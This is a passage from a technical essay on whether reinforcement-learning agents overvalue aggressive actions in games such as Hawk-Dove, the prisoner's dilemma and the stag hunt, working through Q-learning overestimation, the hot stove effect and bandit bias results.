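The rare action's overestimate lasts so long for two reasons. The learner updates it only one step in ten, and the target for each update is 90% of the same overestimate, so an average step removes just 0.05% of the error. If the common action had been the overestimated one, the error would at first have shrunk nine times as fast. An earlier analysis by Lee, Hu and He (2021), in *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning*, gives a general decay factor of

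1 − α × d × (1 − γ)

per step, where d is the share of updates that go to the least updated action in any situation. With the numbers above, this is 0.9995, the same as in the example. A rarely tried action and a long horizon, meaning a discount factor close to 1, both slow the guaranteed recovery, and their effects multiply.

Lee notes that the two rates are upper bounds on the errors, so overestimates need not last longer in every run, and that the analysis does not prove that Q-learning's average error is positive. Overestimates did last longer in a single random run of the worked example, and positive errors also stayed larger for longer in ten runs of Sutton and Barto's left-or-right problem. However, Lee chose the starting errors in the worked example and kept the shares of updates at 90% and 10% regardless of the estimates. An agent that acts on its estimates would take the overrated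 action, and so update it, more often.

### Methods that average over the agent's own actions

SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, uses the estimate of the action the agent actually takes next instead of the highest estimate. Expected SARSA uses the average of all the estimates in the next situation, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each action. Machado explains in a lecture on the method that this takes more computation than SARSA but removes the variance from the random choice of the next action.

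Such methods estimate how well the agent does with its present behavior, including its random trials. In the Hawk-Dove game, an epsilon-greedy agent that prefers holding back still attacks 5% of the time, so a threat is worth 0.975 to it instead of 1. The difference can be much larger when mistakes do more damage. In another example from Sutton and Barto, the agent walks along a cliff, where it loses 100 points for a fall and 1 point for every other step. Q-learning learned the short path along the edge and sometimes fell because of its random moves, while SARSA learned a longer, safer path. Escalation often leads to situations where one random move does great damage, and a method like SARSA lowers the value of entering them.

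Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of update, with and without noise, in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*. They used a very small task and an agent that stored its policy, the probability of choosing each action, in a table separate from its value estimates. One version updated its estimates with the maximum and the other with the average over its policy. Without noise, the maximum version reached the optimal values sooner, because the averaging version had to wait for its policy to improve. Omura and colleagues then added zero-mean random noise to the next-step estimates whenever they calculated a target, to imitate the errors of a neural network. The maximum version settled at values above the optimal ones, while the noise barely affected the averaging version.

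This result depends on the noise not influencing the policy. Omura and colleagues added noise only when calculating targets, so the agent could not learn to favor whichever action the noise had raised. An epsilon-greedy agent takes its policy directly from its noisy estimates, so averaging protects it far less. In the threat example with epsilon at 0.1, Expected SARSA gives 95% of the weight to the higher of the two estimates, which averages 1.5, and 5% to the lower, which averages 0. It would therefore value the threat at 1.43, only slightly below Q-learning's 1.5. An agent that chose at random between attacking and holding back would value the threat at 0.75, which is its true value for an agent that behaves that way.

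## Checking that the aggressive action is the rare and erratic one

Two of the argument's premises are that aggressive actions pay off erratically and that agents rarely try them. An analyst can check the first against the game's payoffs and the second against the agent's current behavior, but also has to check whether noise is causing the error.

### Payoff variance in three games

Suppose the opponent cooperates (in Hawk-Dove, holds back) with probability p. An action that yields x against a cooperating opponent and y otherwise has payoff variance (x − y)² × p(1 − p). Attacking yields 4 or −3, so its variance is 49p(1 − p). Holding back yields 2 or 0, so its variance is 4p(1 − p). When p is one half, the standard deviations are 3.5 and 1, as given earlier.

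Two other standard games give different results. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. In a common version, a player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. In the stag hunt, a hunter who goes after the stag gets 4 if the other hunter does too and 0 otherwise, while a hunter who goes after hare always gets 3. Hunting hare is the uncooperative action because it abandons the joint hunt.

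| Game | Variance of the uncooperative action | Variance of the cooperative action | Uncooperative action truly better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk-Dove | 49p(1 − p) | 4p(1 − p) | p is above 0.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 16p(1 − p) | 9p(1 − p) | always |
| Stag hunt | 0 | 16p(1 − p) | p is below 0.75 |

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for both actions, so a more predictable opponent reduces the noise without changing which action is noisier. The premise that the aggressive action has erratic payoffs holds clearly in Hawk-Dove, holds weakly in this prisoner's dilemma, and fails in the stag hunt.

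In the stag hunt, the same error makes an agent too cooperative. If the other hunter goes after the stag half the time, joining in is worth 2 on average and hunting hare is worth 3. After three attempts at the stag, one agent in eight has succeeded every time, so it values the stag at 4, twice its true value, and wrongly prefers it to the hare.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is worth 1 + 4p and cooperating 3p, so defecting is better in any single round, whatever p is. Within a round, only overestimating cooperation can lead an agent to the wrong choice. Overvaluing defection can do harm only if defecting lowers later payoffs, for example because the opponent retaliates.

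Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, distinguish two motives for defecting. Greed is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, which is 5 − 3 = 2 in the prisoner's dilemma above. Fear is the gain from defecting against a defector, which is 1 − 0 = 1. The payoff for defecting varies by 5 − 1 = 4 and the payoff for cooperating by 3 − 0 = 3. The difference between these ranges always equals greed minus fear, so defection is the noisier action whenever greed exceeds fear, as long as the player gains from the opponent's cooperation whichever action the player takes.

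The prisoner's dilemma that Leibo and colleagues use as their standard example has payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Greed and fear are both 1, so the two actions are equally noisy. Knowing that a conflict is a prisoner's dilemma is therefore not enough to tell whether defecting is the erratic choice.

Variance also doesn't measure whether the surprises are mostly good or bad. Suppose a Hawk-Dove fight costs 100 instead of 10 and the opponent attacks only one time in twenty. Attacking is then worth 1.4 and holding back 1.9. But 81% of agents meet no resistance in their first four attacks, so they value attacking at 4 and wrongly prefer it. The normal approximation would have put that share at about 46%. The argument that agents overvalue aggression is therefore stronger than the variance suggests when attacks usually succeed and occasionally bring a large loss. When attacks usually fail and occasionally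 win a great deal, most agents see only failures and undervalue attacking.

### Rarity depends on the agent's current behavior

An epsilon-greedy agent rarely tries the action it currently prefers less. Suppose two such agents, with epsilon at 0.1, each play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that cooperates half the time. One prefers cooperating and defects five times, so the standard errors of its payoff estimates are 0.89 for defecting and 0.15 for cooperating. The other prefers defecting and cooperates five times, so its standard errors are 0.21 for defecting and 0.67 for cooperating. The second agent's estimate for cooperating is less reliable than its estimate for defecting, even though defecting has the more variable payoff.

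An agent that chooses its preferred action 95% of the time tries it 19 times as often as the other, so the preferred action's variance would have to be more than 19 times as large for its estimate to be less reliable. Even in Hawk-Dove, the variance of attacking is only about 12 times that of holding back, so an agent that mostly attacks estimates the value of attacking more precisely than the value of holding back. After 95 attacks and five rounds of holding back, for example, the standard error is 0.36 for attacking and 0.45 for holding back.

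An agent's preferred action can also change during training. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) studies two agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and remember the previous round. A strategy assigns a preferred action to each of the four possible combinations of previous moves. When exploration and the step size stay constant, the agents never settle permanently on any strategy.

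Under win-stay, lose-shift, a common strategy, an agent cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. Its rare action is therefore defection after matching moves and cooperation after different ones. An analyst who counts trials over a whole run would miss this difference, which matters because each situation has its own estimates.

Meylahn and Schäfer also derived an approximate rule for when cooperative strategies take up most of the time. For each strategy, they find the situation where the two action values are closest, since fluctuations can reverse the agent's preference most easily there. They then compare this smallest gap between win-stay, lose-shift and constant defection. When exploration is negligible, win-stay, lose-shift is the more stable of the two if the discount factor exceeds

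(greed + fear) / (payoff of mutual cooperation − payoff of mutual defection).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this threshold is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, and it rises to about 2.0 with epsilon at 0.1. A discount factor cannot exceed 1, so the rule predicts that defection will dominate in this game, making cooperation the rarely tried action most of the time. The rule is a heuristic, but in simulations of 13,680 parameter combinations, each with ten starting points and 200 million rounds, it got between 0.85 and 0.95 on a measure where 1 is perfect and always predicting the same outcome scores at most 0.5.

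Cooperation can also stay rare because it fails when only one agent tries it. *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) describes phases in which two Q-learners mostly defect and can escape only if they try cooperating at about the same time. With epsilon at 0.1, this happens by chance in only one round in 400. An agent that cooperates alone gets the lowest payoff in the game.

### Overestimates caused by a changed opponent

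An agent can also overrate an action because its estimate is stale, meaning that the agent formed it against the other agents' earlier behavior and has not updated it since. An analyst who looks only at the agent's values could easily mistake this for the effect of noise.

Suppose an agent has attacked a hundred times in Hawk-Dove against an opponent that always held back. Every attack earned 4 points, so the agent's estimate of attacking's value is 4, with no sampling error. The opponent then starts attacking every time, which makes attacking worth −3. The estimate is now 7 points too high, and more trials before the change would not have reduced this error.

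A larger sample slows the correction. If the agent keeps a plain average and still values holding back at 2, which was correct against the old opponent, it must lose 41 fights before its estimate for attacking falls below 2. With a constant step size of 0.1, it must lose only four. A constant step size makes estimates noisier, as the left-or-right example showed, but lets them adjust when the opponent changes. To tell the two causes apart, an analyst can freeze the opponent's policy and collect fresh trials.

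When both players are learning, each one changes the other's situation. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows how this can produce a repeating cycle. In its game, two players each have 2 dollars and can keep them or invest them in a shared pool, which grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and is split equally. With g at 1.8, both get 3.6 if both invest and 2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor gets 1.8 and the other gets 3.8. Keeping the money (defection) always pays 0.2 more than investing. Each action's payoff varies by 1.8 depending on what the other player does, so neither action is noisier.

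The players are epsilon-greedy Q-learners with no memory of earlier rounds. The cycle goes as follows.

1. Both learners prefer cooperating, and their estimates for cooperation are close to the value of mutual cooperation.
2. Now and then one of them defects at random. Because the other is cooperating, this pays well, and the estimate for defecting gradually rises above the estimate for cooperating.
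3. That learner starts defecting regularly. The other now earns much less by cooperating, so its estimate for cooperation falls quickly and it starts defecting too.
4. Mutual defection pays only 2 each. Both learners are defecting in most rounds, so their estimates for defection fall quickly.
5. They rarely try cooperating, so their estimates for it hardly change. These estimates soon exceed the falling estimates for defection, both learners return to cooperating, and the cycle starts again.

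If the learners care only about the current round and epsilon is 0.1, defecting against a learner that prefers cooperating is worth 3.71, and cooperating with it is worth 3.51. Once the opponent prefers defecting, these values fall to 2.09 and 1.89, so estimates that were accurate in the cooperative phase are now 1.62 too high for both actions. But a learner that has switched to defecting updates its estimate for defection 19 times as often as its estimate for cooperation, so it soon corrects its overestimate of defection, while its overestimate of cooperation lasts.

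Stale estimates therefore make these learners less aggressive than their own payoffs would justify. Banchio and Mantegazza give a formula for the share of time the learners cooperate when updates are very small and both learners start with the same estimates. For g = 1.8 and epsilon = 0.1, the share is about 99%. The cycle can occur only if epsilon is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g), which is two-thirds for g = 1.8 and about 18% for g = 1.2. Above this threshold both learners settle on defecting, and below it the outcome depends on their starting estimates.

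In Hawk-Dove, the same process can favor aggression. Suppose an agent's opponent attacks 45% of the time, so attacking is worth 0.85 and holding back 1.1. The agent holds back and seldom updates its estimate for attacking. If the opponent begins to attack 90% of the time, holding back is worth only 0.2, and the agent's estimate for it soon falls below 0.85. The agent then switches to attacking, even though attacking is now worth −2.3, because its estimate for attacking dates from when the opponent attacked less often.

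### When equal learning rates remove the cycle

Banchio and Mantegazza trace the cycle to unequal learning rates, meaning that the learner updates its estimates for some actions faster than for others. They prove that if a learner updates all its estimates at the same rate, it will learn to play the dominant strategy (the action that is best whatever the other players do) in any game where every player has one. If that action is only sometimes strictly better than the alternatives, the proof also requires the other players to keep trying every action with some minimum probability.

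A learner could equalize the rates by choosing all its actions equally often, but it would then never use what it had learned. If it knows enough about the game, it can instead calculate after each round the payoff every action would have had against the opponent's actual move, and update all the estimates.

In the investment game, equal rates lead both players to defect, so each earns 2 instead of the 3.6 from mutual cooperation. Better estimates make the learners more aggressive here. Banchio and Mantegazza use the same result to explain earlier simulations of competing firms. Firms that updated their value estimate only for the price they had charged settled on high prices, while firms that updated their estimates for every price ended up competing.

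The cycle also depends on the players switching at nearly the same time. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) simulated two pricing algorithms and varied how often they updated their prices simultaneously. With two prices and epsilon at 0.2, the algorithms alternated between cooperative and competitive phases during 100,000 simultaneous updates. When the updates then became independent, the estimates declined and the algorithms came to charge the low price most of the time. An algorithm that returned to the high price found its competitor still charging the low one, so the two could not resume cooperating.

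Other work disagrees about how far the cycle extends to ordinary learners. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) notes that the mathematics behind it assumes a vanishing step size, and that its predictions can be far from simulated behavior when the step size is not small. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024) studied bandit algorithms, which estimate the value of each action without considering how it affects later rounds. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two such learners never developed lasting cooperation if they kept exploring at a constant rate, but always did if they used deterministic rules such as upper confidence bound methods, which favor little-tried actions by adding a bonus to their estimated values.

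These results make it hard to predict which way stale estimates will push a pair of learners without knowing their step sizes, exploration rules and timing. An analyst can instead check when the agent last updated its estimate for attacking and whether its opponents have changed since then.

### When aggression pays

An agent may also attack often because attacking is the better choice. In the best-known experiments on learned aggression, Leibo and colleagues trained deep Q-networks, which are Q-learners that store their estimates in a neural network. In their Gathering game, two agents collect apples that are worth 1 point each and grow back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam at its rival, and two hits remove the rival for a set time. Firing earns no points directly, but it can leave the attacker alone with the apples.

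After 40 million training steps, agents fired more when apples were scarce or when a hit removed a rival for longer. The researchers then took aggressive policies from the scarce settings and peaceful ones from the abundant settings and played them against each other. They calculated payoffs from the rewards the policies earned, so errors in the agents' estimates could not affect the result. Most of the settings that were social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. In those, the aggressive policy earned more against either kind of opponent, even though two aggressive agents each earned less than two peaceful ones.

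This supports the view that the agents learned to attack because attacking increased their rewards, but it does not show that their value estimates were accurate. Leibo and colleagues did not report value errors, and some of their other results have more than one possible explanation. For example, agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive. The researchers suggest this is probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes later, but giving more weight to future rewards also lets Q-learning accumulate more overestimation.

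Similarly, agents were less aggressive when they learned from a larger store of recent experience. The researchers attribute this to agents getting better at avoiding the beam, but more data could also have reduced errors in the estimates. Larger networks made agents more aggressive, which the researchers explain by how hard it is to aim at a moving rival. In Wolfpack, their other game, cooperative hunting required more coordination, and larger networks made agents more cooperative.

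Firing the beam was not especially rare in Gathering. The agents had eight actions, and epsilon fell from 1 to 0.1 during training. Even at 0.1, an agent that never preferred firing would fire in about 1.25% of steps, or about a dozen times in a 1,000-step episode. Removing a rival was probably much rarer, because it took two hits. An analyst should therefore also count how often the agent has experienced the outcomes that determine an attack's value.

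Later work has mostly treated aggression as a problem of incentives. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) says that agents that learn only from their own rewards are liable to get caught in social dilemmas. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which still uses Gathering, says that attacking is a way to monopolize the apples but wastes time and lowers total welfare. An attacker can still gain when total welfare falls, so the lower total isn't evidence that it overestimated its attack.

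Agents can also settle into unequal roles without being rewarded for aggression itself. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025), two deep Q-networks learned to avoid colliding with each other. The agents started from symmetric positions, but their learned policies split the burden of avoidance unequally. If one agent always yields, the other does better by not yielding. In the running example, attacking an opponent that always holds back gives a reward of 4 instead of 2, so a persistent attacker may have an accurate estimate of the attack's value.

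A direct test of the argument about aggression would compare estimated and true values for aggressive actions and for the alternatives. A limited search of the literature found no study that reports the error separately for attacks or defections, though one may exist. Research on overestimation in groups of learners generally covers the maximum over all actions. For example, *Reputation in public goods cooperation under double Q-learning protocol* (2025) studies a game about contributing to a common fund, using a double estimator that chooses an action with one estimate and values it with another. Its argument for why this reduces overestimation concerns whichever action has the highest estimate, cooperative or not.

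The nearest measurement comes from *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), in which two deep Q-networks played a zero-sum game. Equally skilled players should expect a total reward of about 0, but in most situations both networks predicted about 0.5. They could not both be right, since one player's gain is the other's loss. The researchers expected that with more accurate estimates, the networks would probably collaborate earlier in training and under rewards that gave them less incentive to do so. That would fit the claim that overestimation favors conflict, but they did not test it. Their error figure also covers the whole game, not particular moves.

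## Checking whether the agent's own trials correct or reverse the error

An agent that overrates attacking will attack and get evidence that can correct its estimate, while an agent that underrates attacking will hold back and learn little more about it. Overestimates therefore tend to disappear while underestimates last, so a learner should end up undervaluing actions that it rarely tries and that pay off erratically. This is the strongest objection to the argument that agents overvalue aggression, because it reaches the opposite conclusion from the same two premises.

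This asymmetry is the hot stove effect, which Denrell and March (2001) named in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. People and organizations often seem averse to risk and change, and Denrell and March showed that repeating whatever has succeeded is enough to produce both tendencies. Such learning works against attacking when an agent usually holds back, because an attack is then both risky and new.

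### What further trials do in the example

After four trial attacks, the agent's estimate for attacking averages 2.6 in the 5 cases of 16 where attacking looks better, and about −0.45 in the other eleven. Suppose the agent now acts on what it has learned. In the five cases it goes on attacking, and with enough further attacks its estimate returns to the true value of 0.5. In the other eleven it holds back and its estimate stays where it was. The average over all sixteen cases is then

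(5 × 0.5 + 11 × (−0.45)) / 16 ≈ −0.16.

The true value is 0.5, so the estimate is now 0.66 too low on average. Before the extra attacks, the high and low estimates cancelled out, but the extra attacks removed only the high ones.

A purely greedy agent stops attacking as soon as its estimate falls to 1 or lower, so it would not attack long enough for the estimate to reach 0.5. In this game its final estimate in the five cases always lies between 0.5 and 1, which puts the average over all sixteen between −0.16 and 0. The correction also loses points, because each further attack earns on average half a point less than holding back. An agent that won three of its first four attacks makes between 10 and 16 more attacks on average before it stops, and one that won all four makes between 24 and 30.

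An epsilon-greedy agent with a constant epsilon never stops attacking completely, so it does correct underestimates, but slowly. Suppose for simplicity that epsilon is 0.1 and that for the next 100 rounds the agent keeps the preference it had after four attacks. It then attacks 95 more times if it prefers attacking and 5 more times if it doesn't. The average estimate falls from 2.6 to 0.58 in the five cases where it prefers attacking and rises from −0.45 to 0.08 in the other eleven. The average over all sixteen cases is 0.23, still 0.27 too low. After 1,000 rounds on the same terms, it would be less than 0.05 too low.

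The underestimate does no damage in this example because attacking is the worse action, but it matters when attacking is better. If the opponent holds back 70% of the time, attacking is worth 1.9 and holding back is worth 1.4. After four attacks, 35% of agents still rate attacking below 1.4. A greedy agent among them never attacks again, which makes it more peaceful than its own rewards justify.

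In the version of the game with an opening threat, further trials can't make the agent underestimate the threat, because its estimate can't fall below the 1 for holding back. As the inflated estimates for attacking fall, the estimated value of threatening falls toward 1. The agent stops threatening once that value drops below the 1.2 it would get by settling, so an overestimate of up to 0.2 can remain without affecting its choice. This takes much longer when one threat can lead to a hundred different opponents, because the agent has to correct each inflated estimate separately.

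### The size of the underestimate

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extended the theory to learners that try a disappointing action less often without dropping it altogether. In his basic model a learner tries an action k times and averages the payoffs. If that average is above some threshold c, the learner tries the action h more times, and otherwise only l more times. It then averages all the payoffs together. When the payoffs are normally distributed with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ, the final average has the expected value

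−σ√k × (h − l) / [√(2π) × (k + l) × (k + h)] × e^(−c²k/2σ²).

The expected estimate is negative whenever h is larger than l. If a learner makes two trials, then ten more when their average is positive or one more when it is negative, the expected estimate is −0.141 for a standard deviation of 1 and −0.705 for a standard deviation of 5. In both cases, about 58% of learners end up with an average below the true value.

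The bias arises because learners try an action less often after bad early results. Suppose the action's true average payoff is 0. A learner that averages +1 over its first two trials and then makes ten more has an expected final average of 2/12, or about 0.17. A learner that averages −1 over its first two trials and then makes only one more has an expected final average of −2/3, so most of its initial error remains.

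In the attacking example, c is the threshold minus the true value, or 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With four first attacks, a standard deviation of 3.5, and 95 or 5 further attacks, the formula gives −0.27, which matches the count over the sixteen sequences. When the threshold equals the true value, the bias is proportional to the standard deviation, so it is largest for actions with the most variable results. The bias shrinks towards zero when the threshold is many standard errors from the true value, because the first results then rarely change what the learner does.

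Denrell proves that for any payoff distribution with a finite mean, not just the normal distribution, the final average is too low in expectation if the number of further trials rises strictly with the first average. The final average is too high in expectation if the number of further trials falls as the first average rises. The same holds for learners that give recent payoffs more weight, such as a Q-learner with a constant step size, provided they start with a correct estimate.

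Denrell also considers a Bayesian learner, which starts with a correct prior (an accurate picture of how the true values of such actions are distributed) and gives small samples less weight. Its beliefs are unbiased when averaged over all the actions it might meet, but most such learners still end up below the prior mean if they sample more after good results. In a simulation with a prior of mean 0 and variance 1 and the same numbers of trials as before, 53.4% of learners had a negative belief when the payoff variance was 1 and 57.7% when it was 5. The average is still unbiased because the pessimists stop early and hold mild beliefs, while the smaller group of optimists hold stronger ones.

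### Which learning rules produce it

Denrell's model has two periods, but most agents adjust their behavior after every trial. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved a result that covers such agents. It requires two properties of the rule that decides which action to try next:

- If the rule picks an action, it would also have picked it had that action's average so far been higher and everything else the same.
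- If the rule does not pick an action, that action's past payoffs have no influence on which of the others it picks.

When both properties hold, the expected value of each action's average, measured at a time fixed in advance, is at most the action's true value. The two are equal only if the number of trials does not depend on the payoffs the action has produced. With just two actions, as in Hawk-Dove, the first property is enough. Greedy choice, epsilon-greedy choice and lil' UCB, an upper confidence bound method, have both properties. Nie and colleagues extend the result to Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best given the evidence.

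In their smallest example, two actions each pay 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise. The agent tries each once, then gives the third trial to the one with the higher payoff. If both succeed half the time, both averages are too low by 1/16 in expectation. In simulations with two actions worth 1 and 0.75 and a payoff standard deviation of 1, the bias after eight rounds was between −0.25 and −0.29 depending on the rule, which is as large as the gap between the two actions.

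How long the bias lasts depends on exploration. After 1,000 rounds the greedy rule still had a bias of about −0.2, because it never returned to actions that had started badly. Epsilon-greedy with a constant epsilon of 0.1 had almost no bias after many rounds. If an agent explored at a constant rate against a stable opponent for a long time, its errors should therefore be small and in both directions.

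Nie and colleagues reconcile this negative bias with the winner's curse. In any single history, the action with the highest average has probably been overrated. But the highest-scoring action varies between histories, and each action's estimate is too low when averaged over all of them.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports a similar effect in larger systems. Agents that received heavy penalties for unsafe behavior early in training explored less and stayed overly conservative. Periodically resetting a deep Q-network counteracted the conservatism but led to significantly more failures during training. A costly lost fight early on could plausibly make an agent less willing to attack, although the experiments did not involve conflict between agents.

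*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained language models on problems in which a default tool sometimes stops opening a chest and the model has to decide when to switch to a hammer. Reinforcement learning moved the models towards the better decision, but only if switching succeeded often enough during training. This supports the objection, since a rarely tried attack gives the learner few successes to reinforce.

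However, when a training run in the same experiments did take off, the model learned a general habit of switching after a failure and applied it to all nine rules, including cases where it had almost never tried the hammer. In a network that shares what it learns between situations, success with one kind of attack could similarly raise the agent's preference for attacks it has hardly tried.

### Preferring the safer of two equally good actions

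The bias in the estimates should also affect the agent's choices. Haupt and Narayanan (2022) proved in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* that it does for epsilon-greedy agents. When one action always gives the same reward and another gives a varying reward with the same average, the probability that the agent chooses the certain action approaches 1, although nobody designed the agent to avoid risk.

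The theorem requires epsilon to shrink to zero, but slowly enough that the agent makes an unlimited number of random trials in total. The certain action must be at least as good on average as any other, and the other actions' payoffs must have symmetric, continuous distributions. The result also holds for a payoff of +1 or −1 with equal chance.

The proof tracks the running total of the risky action's payoffs, each measured relative to the certain payoff. While the total is above zero, the agent prefers the risky action, and the total changes in almost every round. While it is below zero, the agent prefers the certain action, and the total changes only when the agent tries the risky one at random. The total is therefore a random walk that moves quickly above zero and slowly below it, so it spends most of its time below. The walk's chance of staying above zero for n steps is about 1/√(πn),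 or 5.6% for a hundred steps and 0.56% for ten thousand.

A separate calculation shows why epsilon has to shrink for the preference to become complete. If epsilon stays constant, the chance that the agent prefers the risky action in a late round approaches

√(ε/2) / [√(ε/2) + √(1 − ε/2)].

When a risky action and a safe action of known value are equally good on average, the agent prefers the risky one in 19% of late rounds with epsilon at 0.1 and 7% with epsilon at 0.01, however much the risky action's payoffs vary. In Hawk-Dove, attacking and holding back are each worth 1.2 on average if the opponent holds back 60% of the time. An agent that knew the value of holding back and kept epsilon at 0.1 would therefore prefer attacking in only about one late round in five.

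Haupt and Narayanan ran simulations of 100 runs each for cases where their conditions fail. Agents still avoided the risky action when its payoffs were asymmetric. When every action was noisy and no option with a certain payoff was among the best, agents favored the less variable actions but did not settle completely on the safest one. The second case is closer to the Hawk-Dove game, where the payoff from holding back is also somewhat noisy.

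In the simulation most relevant to aggression, the certain action always gave a reward of 0, while the risky one gave rewards between −1 and 1.2, averaging 0.1. An epsilon-greedy agent that keeps exploring enough will eventually favor the risky action, but in the simulation the bias against it persisted for a long time. If attacking an opponent is slightly better than holding back, an agent could likewise hold back for much of its training.

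### Two ways to remove the preference for safety

Haupt and Narayanan propose two changes to the estimates, and both make the agent try the erratic action more often.

One fix is to divide each payoff by the square root of the agent's probability of choosing that action at the time, which gives more weight to payoffs from unlikely actions. With epsilon at 0.1, this multiplies the payoff of a random attack, which had a probability of 5%, by about 4.5, and the payoff of a preferred attack by about 1.03. Random attacks remain rare, but each now moves the running total further. The total's variance per round becomes the same above and below zero, and the agent ends up choosing each action half the time.

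The proof covers two actions that both pay 0 on average, one of them with certainty, and it requires epsilon to shrink more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the round. In simulations, the correction failed when epsilon shrank as fast as 1/t and when the agent had a third action. The adjusted estimates are also not correct averages of the payoffs, because the adjustment is meant to equalize the speed of the random walk.

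Dividing by the probability itself, a standard statistical correction, removes the bias from the estimate. In simulation, it turned the agent from risk-averse to risk-seeking. The calculation for constant epsilon gives the same reversal, since the agent would prefer the risky action in 81% of late rounds instead of 19%. Each random attack counts 20 times under this rule, so a single lucky one can make attacking look best. Nie and colleagues found that this kind of weighting removed the bias in their setting but made the mean squared error of the estimates 2.4 to 4 times as large. A designer who corrects an agent's estimates this way could therefore bring back the overvaluation of aggressive actions that the agent's own trials had removed.

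The other change adds a bonus for actions with few trials. The agent compares

average payoff + ρ × √(ln t / number of trials),

where ρ sets the size of the bonus. If ρ is large enough, the agent ends up choosing equally often among all actions that share the highest average payoff, however many there are and however much they vary. In simulations this worked well with ρ at 2 and failed with ρ at 0.02.

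In the Hawk-Dove example with ρ = 2, an agent that has attacked 4 times in 100 rounds adds a bonus of about 2.1 to its estimate for attacking and 0.4 to its estimate for holding back. If two of its four attacks succeeded, its score is about 2.6 for attacking and 1.4 for holding back, so it attacks again. Without the bonus, it would have held back. The bonus makes the agent attack more than it needs to when attacking is worse, but it keeps the agent from giving up on attacking after a few early losses.

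### When estimates are still too high

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, explain how the hot stove effect and the winner's curse can both be right. They call the earlier title by Nie and colleagues "unfortunately misleading for practitioners", because the theorem behind it applies to one action named in advance and measured at a time fixed in advance. Real analyses often depart from both. Shin and colleagues separate three ways in which results can influence an average:

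| What depends on the results | Typical rule | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|
| How often the agent tries the action | Try successful actions more | Too low |
| When the trials stop | Stop after a success | Too high |
| Which action the analyst looks at | Look at the one with the best average | Too high |

Each effect in the table assumes that the other two choices do not depend on the results. When more than one choice does, the net bias can be positive or negative.

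For an action named in advance, the bias has an exact formula, which holds at any stopping time with a finite expected number of trials:

bias = −(covariance between the action's average and its number of trials) / (expected number of trials).

In the example with 95 or 5 further attacks, the agent ends up with 99 attacks or 9, an average of about 37. The covariance is 9.84, so the bias is −9.84/37.1 ≈ −0.27, as before. The estimates are too low if actions with high averages collect more trials, and too high if good results end the trials early, because high averages then go with few trials.

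The rule for when to stop training can produce a large overestimate on its own. If a designer ends training at an agent's first successful attack, and that success comes on attack n, the agent's average payoff is −3 + 7/n. On average across agents, this is about 1.85, although attacking is worth only 0.5. Half of the agents succeed on the first attempt, so they rate attacking at 4 and leave training ready to attack. Ending training when the agent first reaches a target score is a milder version of the same rule.

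The agent's choice matters because people usually study an attack after the agent has launched it. In Hawk-Dove, an agent that attacks because its estimates favor attacking always overrates it by more than half a point, whatever the average error across all agents. The next table follows the sixteen sequences through further trials. In the middle column, only the agents that preferred attacking make four more attacks. In the last column, those agents make an unlimited number.

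| | After four attacks | Four more attacks if preferred | Unlimited attacks if preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate over all agents | 0.5 | 0.17 | −0.16 |
| Agents that prefer attacking | 31% | 23% | 0% |
| Overestimation among those agents | 2.1 | 1.48 | none left |

In the middle column, the average estimate is too low, yet nearly a quarter of agents still prefer attacking and overrate it by about 1.5 points. Both sides of the dispute describe the same agents. The hot stove effect lowers the average and reduces the number of agents that wrongly attack, but those attacking at any given moment are still too optimistic.

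Shin and colleagues show that the effects that raise an option's average can outweigh the one that lowers it, even in a standard algorithm. They study lil' UCB as a way to identify the best option. It tries promising options more, stops once one has received far more trials than the rest, and reports that option. They prove that the reported option's average is too high in expectation, for any number of options and any payoff distributions. In simulations with three options, the overestimate was larger when the true values were further apart, because the algorithm stopped after fewer trials.

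An agent that learns against a fixed opponent for a set number of rounds resembles the case that Nie and colleagues analyze. When a developer trains a population of agents and deploys the one with the best results, the situation resembles the case of lil' UCB, and the deployed agent's estimates may well be too high. The same training method can therefore produce underestimates in the laboratory's records and overestimates in the deployed agent.

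### When the hot stove effect discourages cooperation

The hot stove effect biases learners against risky actions, and in some games cooperation is the risky action. *The Hot Stove Effect*, a 2023 review chapter, uses it to explain mistrust as well as risk aversion. Someone who trusts a stranger and is let down avoids such strangers afterwards, and so doesn't find out that most of them are reliable. Someone who distrusts a reliable stranger doesn't discover the mistake either.

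In a stag hunt where the other hunter goes after the stag 80% of the time, joining in is worth 3.2 on average, more than the certain 3 from hunting hare. But one agent in five fails on its first attempt and estimates the value of joining in at 0. If it then acts greedily, it hunts hare for good, even though it never overestimated the value of hunting hare.

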